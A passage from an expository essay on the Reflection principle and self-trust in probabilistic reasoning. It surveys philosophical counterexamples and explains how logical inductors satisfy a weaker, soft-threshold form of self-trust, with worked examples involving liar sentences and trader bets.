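The liar sentence also shows a weakness in the betting argument. Suppose the reasoner is certain of L given that her later probability will be 30 percent. The bookie sells her a share of L for a dollar and cancels the sale if her later probability is anything else. If it is 30 percent, L is true and the share is worth a dollar, so she has paid a fair price. But on the later day she will sell the share for 30 cents, her probability at that point, and lose 70 cents. With a side bet like the earlier one, the bookie can profit in every case. Her present belief is correct, and the loss comes entirely from her later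 price. If she obeyed strict self-trust today, she would avoid the Dutch book only by adopting the later mistake in advance.

Traders in a logical inductor's market can't use these bets on L. The bets require the bookie to trade only when the later price is exactly 30 cents, and a trader whose orders vary continuously with the prices can't do that. The criterion therefore doesn't force a logical inductor to adopt a mistaken form of self-trust.

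### Drugs, forgotten dinners and persuasive friends

Many philosophical objections to van Fraassen's principle involve no self-reference. In David Christensen's example from 1991, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain she will soon take LSQ is also certain she will soon have that confidence, so strict self-trust requires her to be 99 percent confident now that she can fly.

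William Talbott's example, also from 1991, relies only on ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti tonight, and you know that you will eventually forget what you had for dinner. Your only evidence then will be that you eat spaghetti about one night in ten, so your probability that you ate it tonight will be 10 percent. Strict self-trust requires you to lower your probability to 10 percent now, while you are eating the spaghetti.

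Frank Arntzenius showed in 2003 that a reasoner can face a similar problem without forgetting anything. Monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. Suppose you go by the mountains. On the path, you should be certain of your route, and you will later remember it correctly. But once you arrive, you won't be able to tell whether your memories are real, so you will give the mountain route a probability of one half.

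Other examples involve a bias that the person already knows about. In one of Maher's examples, you are 90 percent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. You also know that he is eloquent enough to make you certain that he does. If he doesn't know, he guesses, and he is right half the time. So if you learn that he will make you certain of heads, the probability of heads is 90 percent plus half of the remaining 10, or 95 percent, but strict self-trust requires 100 percent. In Briggs's example, an agnostic is deciding whether to study at a university where the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. She expects to become 90 percent confident that God exists if she goes, but this doesn't seem to be evidence that God exists.

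Some apparent counterexamples to strict self-trust are less convincing. Luc Bovens described a scientist who thinks she has strong evidence for a new hypothesis but knows that scientists in her position usually come to doubt their discoveries within a few months, with good reason. The case is a counterexample only if she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs thinks she should doubt it now, as long as she expects the later evidence to be true and not misleading and expects to weigh it correctly. This seems right, since good reasons to expect a sound refutation are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis.

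### How defenders of the principle reply

One reply is that the principle describes an idealised person. In 1994 Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock imagined "Rational Joe", who sometimes misjudges his evidence but corrects each mistake as soon as he notices it. He expects to overestimate as often as he underestimates, so he has no reason to adjust his later opinion. Strict self-trust requires these errors to balance separately at each probability he might later assign. The person who expects to overreact also makes errors that balance overall, but she is always too high when she assigns 90 percent and always too low when she assigns 30 percent.

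Most people are not Rational Joe, and they know it. Briggs objects that the counterexamples don't require anyone to take a drug or lose a memory. A person only has to suspect that they might, and it's hard to see why that suspicion would be irrational.

Briggs prefers to keep the principle only for people who meet the two conditions about evidence and updating. Anyone else should subtract the error she expects in her later probability. If she expects a later probability of p to be too high by D on average, her present probability, on the supposition that she will later be at p, should be p − D. In Persi's case the expected error is 5 percentage points, which gives the 95 percent. In the simplest version of the drug case, the subtraction removes the drug's whole effect, so learning that she will be confident she can fly doesn't change her opinion.

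Christensen answered the betting argument by saying that bets made at different times don't reveal a fault, because a person's beliefs today and tomorrow don't have to agree any more than two people's beliefs do. Maher also considered the argument fallacious, but he held that under suitable conditions it is irrational to bring about a change in one's beliefs that violates the principle. On his view, it can be reasonable to expect that LSQ would change your mind, even if it is unreasonable to choose to take it.

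Briggs thinks Christensen's answer goes too far, because a person couldn't plan or draw inferences over time if her earlier and later beliefs had no more to do with each other than two strangers' beliefs. Briggs distinguishes incoherent beliefs from self-doubt, which means suspecting that one's beliefs are or will be incoherent. The test is whether the same bets would still lose if the person's beliefs were different. Bets that exploit incoherent beliefs would lose whatever she believed. The bets against someone who violates strict self-trust lose only because of how her beliefs actually turn out, so they show self-doubt, which may be justified. *Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that this test is unreasonably demanding and classifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. The distinction may need a better test, but the liar sentence supports Briggs's main point, because it shows how a reasoner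 can lose bets over time while her present beliefs are exactly right.

According to *Reflections on reflection*, van Fraassen thought that people who state their own probabilities are undertaking a commitment, not merely describing themselves. The paper argues that the Reflection principle, properly interpreted, is less counterintuitive than it looks. On this view, announcing a probability while refusing to stand by one's later opinion is a bit like making a promise while predicting that one will break it. Replying to critics, van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of their examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. He also defended the principle without relying on Dutch books. *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013) also accepts that the principle fails as a rule about whose judgement to rely on, and reinterprets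 it as a rule about what people do when they avow a belief.

On these readings, the principle may still work as an account of sincerity or commitment. But they don't help a reasoner decide how much weight to give her later probabilities, because that depends on whether those probabilities will be accurate. Most philosophers find the unrestricted principle implausible, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. Spohn (2023) still calls it the basic principle of Bayesian reasoning about one's own beliefs, but considers it well known that the principle holds only under restrictions.

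### Which failures come from limited computing time

Unlimited computing power wouldn't solve the problems with drugs and forgetting. A reasoner who knew every theorem could still forget what she had for dinner, and she shouldn't adopt the opinion she will hold after forgetting. A logical inductor doesn't have these problems, even though its computing time is limited, because the same program produces its prices every day, the list of proved sentences only grows, and the program can always recompute an earlier price.

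Some known biases would affect anyone, such as being too easily persuaded by a friend. Others come from having too little time, as when someone estimates the result of a long calculation and knows that her estimates tend to be too high. An unlimited reasoner would do the calculation, while a limited one can correct her later estimates if she remembers the bias and recognises when it applies. A logical inductor eventually corrects such biases if an efficient trader could profit from them, but this may take a very long time.

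Limited computing time also undermines Briggs's proof that a Bayesian has strict self-trust. The proof treats every change of opinion as a response to evidence, and it assumes the reasoner has already worked out how that evidence bears on the question. But a mathematician who rechecks a proof overnight can change her mind without observing anything new. She could count each step she verifies as evidence, but to apply Briggs's proof she would have to know today how every possible discovery should affect her opinion, and working that out may be as hard as checking the steps. Until she has done so, she may violate strict self-trust because she hasn't noticed how her later probability bears on the question, a mistake that more thinking can correct.

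Even a reasoner with unlimited computing power who knows how she will respond to any evidence can't meet Briggs's conditions for L. Each possible body of evidence fixes her later probability for L, and so also whether L is true. If the evidence leaves her below 0.5, L is true and she should have moved to 1. If it leaves her at 0.5 or above, L is false and she should have moved to 0. No response is correct. Any reasoner whose language can describe her own probabilities faces this problem. The detective in Miss Scarlet's case avoids it because her question is about a murder, not her own later opinion.

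## How a logical inductor judges its own present beliefs

Strict self-trust fails because of sentences about what the reasoner will believe later, but even her present beliefs are hard for a logical inductor to judge. Some of the sentences she prices each day are about the prices she is giving that same day. A proof in arithmetic can establish those prices by retracing her program's run. But the run takes more than polynomial time, so the proof may not appear in the deductive process until long after the day is over, and she has to price the sentences without it. She still learns to price them well, except when her price is very close to the number the sentence compares it with.

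### Estimating a number that logic has already fixed

The reasoner's own price for a sentence is a number, but so far she has assigned probabilities only to sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues extend logical induction to numbers by defining a logically uncertain variable, which is a formula that the formal theory proves is true of exactly one number. Examples are "the number that is 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 if it is not" and the output of a slow program on input 7. The reasoner can write down the formula without knowing the number. The definitions below cover numbers between 0 and 1, which is enough for prices.

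To estimate such a number X on day n, she takes the average of n prices:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + Pₙ("X > 2/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")].

Suppose that on day 4 she prices "X > 0" at 1 dollar, "X > 1/4" at 80 cents, "X > 1/2" at 50 cents and "X > 3/4" at 10 cents. Her estimate of X is 2.40 divided by 4, or 0.6. Even if she knew X exactly, the estimate on day n could be off by up to 1/n. For example, if she knew X was 0.6, she would price the first three claims at 1 dollar and the fourth at 0, and the formula would give 0.75. By day 100 this rounding error is at most 0.01. Using one level per day is an arbitrary choice, but it makes the error shrink to zero over time.

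A more familiar way to estimate X is to multiply each possible value by its probability and add up the results. This can go badly wrong before the reasoner has learned that X has only one value. If she gave a probability of 90 percent to each of the four ranges between 0 and 1, and we used the lower end of each range as its value, the total would be

0.9 × (0 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75) = 1.35,

which is impossible for a number between 0 and 1. An average of prices can't leave that range, however confused the prices are.

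In the long run, these estimates behave as expected values should. They converge, and the estimate for a sum approaches the sum of the estimates. If X is 1 when a sentence A is true and 0 when it is false, the estimate for X approaches the price of A. This is because the estimate is the price of a bundle with 1/n of a share in each of the n statements about X. The bundle pays 1 dollar if A is true, since every statement is then true, and nothing if A is false. A share of A pays the same, so a trader could profit from any lasting difference between the two prices.

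### Thresholds that never count a false statement as true

The trader who profits from unsettled prices used soft thresholds, the weights that change continuously between 0 and 1 over a narrow band. The same device lets a trader bet on where a price lies. The weight for "x is between a and b" is the smaller of the weights for "above a" and "below b". With a at 70 cents, b at 80 cents and a band of 4 cents, the weights are:

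| Price x | Above 70 cents | Below 80 cents | Between 70 and 80 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 71 cents | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 75 cents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 77 cents | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 79 cents | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80 cents | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weight is positive only when the statement is true, because each band lies on the side of the cut-off where the statement holds. The weight can be too low, as at 79 cents, where the price is between 70 and 80 but the weight is only 0.25. A trader who bets in proportion to the weight therefore never bets on a false statement, but bets less than he could near the cut-offs.

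### What the reasoner learns about her own prices

Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences A(1), A(2), A(3) and so on. Let B(n) be the sentence "the price of A(n) on day n is between a and b". Choose a margin d(n) for each day, such as 1/n, that is efficiently computable and shrinks to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there are errors e(n), also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

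- if the price of A(n) is between a + d(n) and b − d(n), then the price of B(n) is above 1 − e(n);
- if the price of A(n) is not between a − d(n) and b + d(n), then the price of B(n) is below e(n).

Garrabrant and colleagues call this result introspection. Their August 2016 slides give a simpler version that holds for all large enough n, with a fixed interval and a single small number for both the margin and the error. In the full version, the interval's endpoints, a and b, can change from day to day and can vary continuously with the prices.

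Suppose the interval runs from 70 to 80 cents and the margin on day 100 is 1 cent. If the error is already small, the reasoner is nearly certain that her price for A(100) is in the interval when it is 75 cents, and nearly certain that it isn't when it is 85 cents. But if the price is 79.5 or 80.5 cents, she could give B(100) any probability. On early days, e(n) may be 1 or more, and then the guarantee doesn't limit the probability of B(n) at any price. Whether she judges her price for a particular sentence correctly on a given day depends on whether she has learned by then how B(n) relates to A(n).

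The proof uses a trader that buys B(n) in proportion to the weight for "the price of A(n) is between a and b". It buys only when B(n) is true, so every share it buys eventually pays a dollar. It limits its risk by waiting for earlier shares to pay before it buys many more. This trader would exploit the market if, on infinitely many days, the price of A(n) were clearly inside the interval but B(n) cost less than 99 cents. The other half of the theorem uses a second trader, which sells B(n) when the price of A(n) is below a or above b.

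Neither trader has time to calculate the day's prices. But each trader's order is a formula that takes the price of A(n) as an input, so he can bet on what that price is without calculating it. The prices are the reasoner's beliefs, so she learns about her own beliefs from traders whose orders respond to those beliefs, even though the traders couldn't have predicted them.

The sentences B(n) usually form an efficiently computable sequence, so the theorem also applies to her prices for them. When the price of A(n) is clearly inside the interval, she learns to be nearly certain of B(n), and then nearly certain that her price for B(n) is above 90 cents. The same goes for any fixed number of further levels, though each may take longer to learn. Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that whoever knows something should also know that she knows it. Garrabrant and colleagues aren't sure that this is desirable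 in general, because people may know things without being aware of it, and it is unclear where the chain of knowing that one knows should stop.

### The sentence "my price today is below 80 cents"

A liar sentence shows that the reasoner can't always know which side of a cut-off her price is on. For each day n, let L(n) be a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to "the price of L(n) on day n is below 80 cents". She must therefore give these two sentences nearly the same price in the long run.

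Suppose L(n) costs 75 cents. If she knew which side of the cut-off this price was on, she would be nearly certain of the second sentence, so she would have to price L(n) near 1 dollar. If L(n) instead costs 80 cents or more, she would have to price both sentences near 0. Either way we get a contradiction.

With the margins, she can be unsure which side of 80 cents her price is on only if it is within d(n) of that cut-off. The margin shrinks to zero, so the price of L(n) on day n must converge to 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every fractional cut-off strictly between 0 and 1. In the slides, they use a sentence that is also true when the price is exactly at the cut-off, and the limit is the same.

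No other price would last, because traders would profit from it. If the price is 75 cents, L(n) is true and a trader gains 25 cents on every share he buys, while at 85 cents L(n) is false and he gains 85 cents on every share he sells. A trader with soft thresholds buys below 80 cents and sells above it, trading less as the price gets closer to 80 cents. The reasoner can avoid losing to him only by setting a price so close to 80 cents that he hardly trades.

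He can also make his band narrower each day. A band of 2^(−n) dollars on day n is easy to write down, and the proof still works. From some day onwards, the price of L(n) on day n must therefore be within 2^(−n) dollars of 80 cents. On day 100 that is about 10^(−30) dollars, although the guarantee may start much later than day 100.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a conversation with a friend who has a high-precision brain scanner. The friend asks you how likely it is that, at exactly 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 percent. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80 percent and would make the claim false, but if you become confident that it is false, your probability falls below 80 percent and would make it true. As 10 o'clock approaches, your probability moves back and forth until it is so close to 80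 percent that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

### Why each instance looks 80 percent likely

Each L(n) is either true or false, and we can find out which by computing its price on day n precisely enough. After that, its price goes to 1 or 0. The inductor gives L(n) a probability of 80 percent on day n because traders gain and lose different amounts on the two sides of the cut-off.

Suppose a trader buys one share of L(n) every day at very nearly 80 cents. He gains 20 cents when the price is just below the cut-off, because L(n) is then true, and loses 80 cents when the price is at or just above it, because L(n) is then false. He breaks even if L(n) is true on 80 percent of days. If it were true on 90 percent, he would gain an average of 10 cents a day. If it were true on 70 percent, a trader who sold a share every day would gain the same amount.

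The earlier theorem about bias implies that the fraction of true sentences among L(1) to L(n) either converges to 80 percent or keeps returning arbitrarily close to it. The same holds on any infinite set of days that an efficient rule selects, even if the rule varies continuously with the prices. So no such rule can pick out infinitely many days on which the fraction converges to 90 percent.

A small market shows how the two sides can come to have these shares. One trader, the reader, buys one share if the price is 79 cents, sells one if it is 81, and adjusts its order linearly in between. A second trader, the doubter, thinks L(n) is false and sells a tenth of a share at any price. Their orders cancel at 79.9 cents, where L(n) is true, so the doubter loses about 2 cents. If a believer who always buys a tenth of a share replaces the doubter, the price becomes 80.1 cents, L(n) is false, and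 the believer loses about 8 cents.

In both cases the reader wins and the other trader's opinion makes itself false. With a budget of 1 dollar each, the doubter lasts about 50 days and the believer about 12. If these two take turns trading until their money runs out, L(n) is true on about 80 percent of those days. In a full logical inductor, the reader couldn't keep winning like this forever, because the price would approach the middle of his range.

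### Estimating her own probability

Although the reasoner may not know which side of 80 cents her price is on, she can still know roughly what it is. Her price for A(n) on day n is a logically uncertain variable, because her program fixes it, so she can estimate it like any other number. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches the price itself:

Pₙ(A(n)) − Eₙ("the price of A(n) on day n") tends to 0 as n grows.

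Suppose the price of A(100) is 63.7 cents. Her estimate of this price is the average of her prices for the 100 statements "the price is above 0 cents", "the price is above 1 cent", and so on up to 99 cents. Suppose she has learned to judge these statements correctly when the cut-off is more than 1 cent from the price. She is then nearly certain that the 63 statements with cut-offs up to 62 cents are true and that those with cut-offs of 65 cents or more are false. Only the statements for 63 and 64 cents are in doubt. Each adds at most 1 cent to the average, so her estimate is between about 63 and 65 cents whatever prices she gives them.

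This is why the result needs no exception for prices near a cut-off. The price of L(n) and her estimate of it both approach 80 cents, even though she can't tell whether the price is above or below that. She can also be nearly certain that the price is between 79 and 81 cents.

The same result holds for other quantities. If X(n) is the output of a slow program, the inductor's estimate of X(n) approaches its estimate of its own current estimate of X(n). If the two stayed apart, a trader could bet on the difference, because he can read the inductor's current estimate directly from the day's prices.

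### Whether the paradox is only hidden in later digits

In slides for a talk on the work, Garrabrant and colleagues list among its lessons that introspection need not lead to mathematical paradoxes. A sceptic might object that they have only hidden the paradox in digits that nobody inspects. Whether L(n) is true depends on a tiny difference between its price and 80 cents. The reasoner's own program has just settled the answer, and anyone who looked at enough digits of the price would know it, yet she gives L(n) a probability of about 80 percent.

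Garrabrant and colleagues treat continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can read the prices. Such a limit is natural for a bounded reasoner, who can't act on differences too small to detect. The researchers suspect that similar limits could help bounded reasoners avoid the classic paradoxes in general.

Any price the reasoner gives a liar sentence is wrong, so reading more digits wouldn't make her price for L(n) accurate. In this case, the price is off by more than 20 cents. If she saw that it was just below 80 cents and raised it to 1 dollar before the day ended, she would make L(n) false. Traders can inspect more of the later digits each day, but the price depends on their orders, so it moves closer to 80 cents as they do.

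The brain scanner shows how much the paradox depends on perfect precision. Suppose the scanner is slightly unreliable, and its chance of reporting "below 80 percent" falls steadily from 1, when your probability is 79 percent, to 0, when it is 81. If the claim is about what the scanner will report, there is a probability p that is exactly right, because the equation

p = (0.81 − p)/0.02

has the solution p = 0.794, to three places. At that probability, the scanner has a 79.4 percent chance of reporting "below". No such solution exists for L(n), because its truth value jumps at 80 cents.

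The objection does show that the guarantee holds only against efficient traders who respond continuously to the prices. The 80 percent describes how likely L(n) appears to those traders, and chance doesn't decide whether L(n) is true. A trader with unlimited time could still win money from the reasoner on every L(n), as on any other liar sentence.

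## The weaker self-trust condition and its proof

A logical inductor learns roughly what its own current prices are. Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to its future prices in four theorems that build on one another. First, the reasoner's present estimate of a quantity comes to match the estimate she expects to make later. Second, her present probability for a sentence comes to match the probability she expects to give it later. Third, both matches still hold when she counts only the cases in which her later prices meet some condition, as long as a soft threshold expresses the condition. The fourth theorem is the self-trust condition, which follows from the third in three lines.

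### Naming a later day

The theorems compare her beliefs on day n with her beliefs on some later day f(n). The rule f that picks the later day must be a deferral function, which means that

- f(n) is greater than n for every n, and
- some program computes f(n) in time polynomial in f(n).

The later day f(n) can be tomorrow (n + 1), day 2n, day 2^n, or even day Ack(n, n). Functions that grow this fast are allowed because the time limit for computing f(n) depends on the value of f(n). If f(n) = 2^n, the later day on day 10 is day 1,024, and the program that computes f may take a number of steps polynomial in 1,024.

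The time limit ensures that a trader can recognise the later day when it comes. On day m, the trader has time polynomial in m, which is enough to check, for every earlier day n, whether f(n) = m. Suppose instead that f(n) were n + 1 when the Ack(n, n)-th digit of pi is even and n + 2 when it is odd. The later day would always come within two days, but as far as anyone knows, no efficient trader could work out which of the two days it was.

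The reasoner must also be able to write sentences about the later day. On day 10 she can't write out Ack(10, 10) in digits, so her sentences contain the program for f and the number 10 instead. The theory proves that this short name and the full number refer to the same day.

### Expecting today what she will expect later

Take an efficiently computable sequence of logically uncertain variables X(1), X(2), X(3) and so on, each between 0 and 1. These could be the outputs of a slow program. Write E′ for an estimate that she makes on day f(n), and P′ for a price that she sets on that day. The first theorem is that

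Eₙ(X(n)) − Eₙ(E′(X(n))) tends to 0 as n grows.

So she can't go on forever thinking that these quantities are low while expecting to learn tomorrow that they are high.

Suppose that on infinitely many days she estimates X(n) at 0.4 but expects her later estimate of it to be 0.6. Her estimates are prices of bundles of shares, so a trader can spend 40 cents on a bundle that pays X(n) dollars and sell, for 60 cents, a bundle that pays E′(X(n)) dollars. This leaves him with 20 cents.

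Suppose that on day f(n) her estimate of X(n) has risen to 0.75. The trader sells his first bundle for 75 cents. He still owes E′(X(n)) dollars on the second bundle, but E′(X(n)) is now her current estimate, and she has learned to know her current estimates. She therefore prices the second bundle at about 75 cents too, and he buys it back. If her estimate had fallen to 0.1, he would have sold one bundle and bought back the other for about 10 cents each. In either case he keeps about 20 cents, without knowing anything about X(n) or waiting for a proof of its value.

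### What the full proof adds

The proof in the paper's appendix divides this trade between two more general results. One, the theorem about present estimates, is that her estimate of a quantity approaches her estimate of that estimate. To apply it on the later day, f(n), Garrabrant and colleagues define a new sequence whose mth member is X(n) if m = f(n) for some n, and 0 otherwise. An efficient program can write out this sequence only because traders can recognise the later day, so this is the step that needs the time limit on f.

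The other result, called preemptive learning, extends the match from day f(n) back to day n. Suppose that the nth bundle in a sequence always reaches a price of at least b on day n or later. Then its price on day n can't be below b by a fixed margin for infinitely many n, because a trader could profit by buying it then and selling it after the rise. Here the bundle consists of a purchase of X(n) and a sale of E′(X(n)). Its price is close to zero on day f(n), so in the long run it can't be much below zero on day n. The same argument with buying and selling swapped shows that it can't be much above zero either.

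The trader in this proof sells its bundle as soon as the price has risen enough, which happens by day f(n) at the latest.

The trader's bundle differs slightly from the one behind the reasoner's later estimate. On day n the trader buys shares in n statements of the form "X(n) is above i/n", while on day f(n) the reasoner averages its prices for f(n) such statements. A separate lemma shows that the difference between the average over n statements and the average over f(n) statements shrinks to zero as n grows.

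Debt is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a trader spends 1 dollar every day on a bundle he can eventually sell for 2, but he can't sell the bundle he buys on day n until day 4n. By day 1,000 he has spent 1,000 dollars and sold only the first 250 bundles, for 500 dollars. He eventually profits on every bundle, but his debt grows without limit, so he doesn't exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by limiting the total size of the purchases the trader has open at any time. He scales each new purchase down to fit within the limit, and frees the money committed to an old purchase once he has verified that it can no longer lose. If the mispricing keeps recurring, he can reinvest the same money forever, and his profits grow without bound.

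Reinvestment can be very slow. Suppose f(n) = 2^n, and a trader puts his whole limit into one purchase on day 10. He may have to wait until day 1,024 to sell it. If he then buys again, he may have to wait until day 2^1,024, or about day 10^308, to sell. A logical inductor can therefore take much longer to learn to trust its beliefs about the remote future than its beliefs about tomorrow.

The published proof also seems to have a small gap. The definition of a deferral function allows f to map two days to the same later day, as happens when f(n) is the next power of 2 after n. The new sequence would then need two terms in the same position. The gap looks easy to close, because a trader can spread its money over all the variables that share a later day and put more on those with larger errors. The appendix uses this method in the lemma about the two averages.

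### From estimates to probabilities

The second theorem is the same result for sentences. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences A(1), A(2), A(3) and so on,

Pₙ(A(n)) − Eₙ(P′(A(n))) tends to 0 as n grows.

It follows from the first theorem if X(n) is the truth value of A(n) (1 if true, 0 if false), because her estimate of a truth value approaches the price of the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "no expected net update". For example, if she knows that she will later give the sentences in the sequence probabilities of 30 and 70 percent alternately, she starts giving them those probabilities now.

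This is the long-run form of the rule about averages, which is weaker than van Fraassen's Reflection principle. The proof-checker who expects to overreact obeys the rule, since she is 60 percent confident in the proof today and equally likely to end up at 90 or 30, which average to 60. But she violates Reflection, because she thinks the proof is only 70 percent likely to be correct if she ends up at 90. The second theorem doesn't exclude beliefs like hers, because it averages over all the cases.

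### Counting only some of the possible futures

The third theorem separates the cases by giving each a weight. For every day m, let w(m) be a number between 0 and 1, given by an efficiently computable formula that can use the prices up to day m and varies continuously with them. Write w′ for the weight on day f(n). Then

Eₙ(X(n) × w′) − Eₙ(E′(X(n)) × w′) tends to 0 as n grows.

The first theorem is the special case in which the weight is always 1.

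For the proof-checker, let w′ be the soft-threshold weight for "my later probability is above 50 percent", with a narrow band. The weight is 1 if she ends up at 90 percent and 0 if she ends up at 30 percent. She estimates the product of the proof's truth value and w′ at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the product of her later probability and w′ at 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. These estimates should be equal, so a trader buys the first product for 35 cents and sells the second for 45.

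On the later day, anyone can work out the weight from the prices. If it is 1, the trader's purchase is equivalent to a share of "the proof is correct". He sells that share for 90 cents and owes 90 cents on what he sold earlier. If the weight is 0, what he bought and what he sold are both worth nothing. He keeps 10 cents in both cases.

Van Fraassen's bookie made the same 10 cents from her by using a sharp condition, which the continuity rule forbids. Traders can make nearly the same bet with a soft weight, and the criterion protects the reasoner only from bets weighted this way.

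The proof of the third theorem uses the same steps as before. On day f(n), the reasoner's estimate of X(n) is close to her estimate of that estimate, and multiplying both by w′ keeps them close. Preemptive learning then implies that the corresponding estimates on day n are also close.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest thinking of each X(n) as the value of a bundle of goods. They then divide both sides of the third theorem by the expected weight. Informally, the result is that if the reasoner supposes she will later value the bundle at more than 70 cents, her present estimate of its value is about equal to what she expects her later estimate to be.

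### Deriving self-trust in three lines

To get from the weighted result to self-trust, let T be the truth value of A(n), and let w′ be the soft-threshold weight for "P′(A(n)) is above p". The sign ≈ means the difference between the two sides tends to 0 as n grows, and ≳ means any amount by which the left side falls below the right tends to 0.

1. Eₙ(T × w′) ≈ Eₙ(P′(A(n)) × w′), by the third theorem with T in place of X(n).
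2. P′(A(n)) × w′ ≥ p × w′ in every case, because w′ is positive only when P′(A(n)) is above p.
3. Therefore Eₙ(T × w′) ≳ p × Eₙ(w′).

The last line is the self-trust condition. If we divide both sides by the expected weight, it means roughly that the reasoner's present probability for A(n), conditional on her later probability being above p, is at least p.

The third theorem is about her later estimate of T rather than her later price for A(n), so line 1 substitutes one for the other, which works because the two numbers approach each other. Line 2 requires that the soft threshold's band not extend below p. If it did, the weight could be positive when the later probability was slightly less than p, and the inequality could fail. Line 3 follows because her estimates eventually satisfy inequalities that the theory can prove. The appendix reaches the same result by proving the inequality for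 day f(n) first and then carrying it back to day n.

The number p can change from day to day and depend continuously on the prices. For example, p could be today's price plus 10 percentage points, so the condition also covers cases where she learns only that she will become much more confident. The width of the band can be fixed or shrink over time.

The same reasoning with the weight for "below p" gives an upper limit instead of a lower one. With the weight for "between 60 and 62 percent", the third theorem gives both limits. So if she learns, by this soft standard, that her later probability will be between 60 and 62 percent, her present probability should be in about that range too. This is close to strict self-trust, which would require the same for a single exact value.

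### An example with three possible futures

Suppose n is large enough that the errors are negligible, and the reasoner thinks her later probability for a sentence A will be 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9. The table uses a soft threshold at 0.5 with a band 0.05 wide.

| Later probability | Chance | Chance × later probability | Weight for "above 0.5" | Contribution after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
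| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1 | 0.46 | | 0.36 |

By the second theorem, her present price for A is about 0.46. The expected weight is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so learning only that her later probability will be above 0.5 would raise her probability for A to 0.36/0.5 = 0.72.

The self-trust condition requires her estimate of T × w′ to be at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual value is 0.36. The third theorem requires the estimate to be 0.36, so the theorem is stricter than the condition derived from it.

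With a wider band, from 0.5 to 0.7, the weight at 0.6 is only a half. The expected weight is then 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35, the weighted total is 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, and the estimate is about 0.77. The estimate is slightly higher because the wider band gives less weight to futures just above the cut-off.

Suppose she priced T × w′ at 20 cents, which violates the condition. With the narrow band, a trader could buy it and sell half a unit of w′ for 25 cents, keeping the 5-cent difference. If she later ends up at 0.2, neither pays anything. If she ends up at 0.6 or 0.9, he sells a share of A for 60 or 90 cents and owes 50 cents on the half unit. He makes at least 5 cents in every case.

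### The sentence "my future probability will be below 0.5"

For each n, let L(n) be a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner's probability for it on day f(n) is below 0.5. On day f(n), traders push that probability towards 0.5, as they do with liar sentences about the present. The reasoner's probability for L(n) on day n also tends to 0.5, by preemptive learning.

A sharp condition would fail for this sentence. Suppose the weight were 1 whenever the later probability was at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The weight would then be 1 exactly when L(n) is false, so the estimate of T × w′ would have to be about 0. She gives L(n) a probability of about one half of being false, so the right side of the condition would be about 0.5 × 0.5, and the condition would require 0 to be at least about 0.25.

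With a soft threshold at 0.5, the left side is still 0, because the weight is positive only when L(n) is false. The right side now tends to 0 as well, because the later price may be above 0.5, but by so little that the soft weight is close to 0. With a band 0.01 wide, for example, a price of 0.500001 gets a weight of 0.0001, whereas the sharp condition gives it a weight of 1.

If the cut-off is 0.4 and the band is 0.05 wide, a later price near 0.5 gets a weight of 1. The expected weight is therefore about 1, and the estimate of T × w′ is about 0.5, her present price for L(n). The condition requires this estimate to be at least about 0.4 × 1, so she meets it. With a cut-off of 0.6, the weight is almost certainly 0, and both sides of the condition are again about 0.

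Her answers therefore depend on how precisely someone describes her future probability. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone asks her how likely such a sentence is to be true if her future probability for it will be exactly 0.5, and she answers that it is very unlikely. If the condition is only that her future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, she answers roughly 0.5.

"Logical Induction" calls the weaker condition more desirable than a sharp one because it lets the reasoner do better than her future self on paradoxical sentences. On other questions she still trusts her future self in the ordinary way, taking her future confidence in a claim as a sign that the claim is probably true. For example, if she learns that she will be more than 95 percent confident of a sentence, she gives it a probability of at least about 95 percent now, even if she had thought it unlikely.

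### What the weaker condition gives up

Strict self-trust would hold on every day, for every sentence and every exact value of the reasoner's later probability. The logical inductor's condition is weaker in four ways.

- It is not exact. The estimate may fall short of what the condition requires by an error that shrinks to zero, and the condition sets only a lower limit.
- It does not cover single sentences. The guarantee is about efficiently computable sequences, so on any particular day she may distrust her future opinion of any particular sentence.
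- It does not allow sharp conditions. She can suppose that her later probability will be above p by a soft threshold, but not that it will be exactly p, or at least p.
- It gives no date by which the trust sets in.

We can turn a single sentence A into a sequence by repeating it every day, but then her present price for A and her expected later price tend to the same limit, so the result adds little to the fact that the price converges.

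The proofs give no date for when her self-trust begins because the criterion allows any finite number of bad days, so it can't imply a date on its own. The date may also differ between deferral functions. She may come to trust her opinions on day 2n long before she trusts those on day 2^n, and there is no single day when her trust in all of them begins. No program could compute such dates in general for the prices of theorems.

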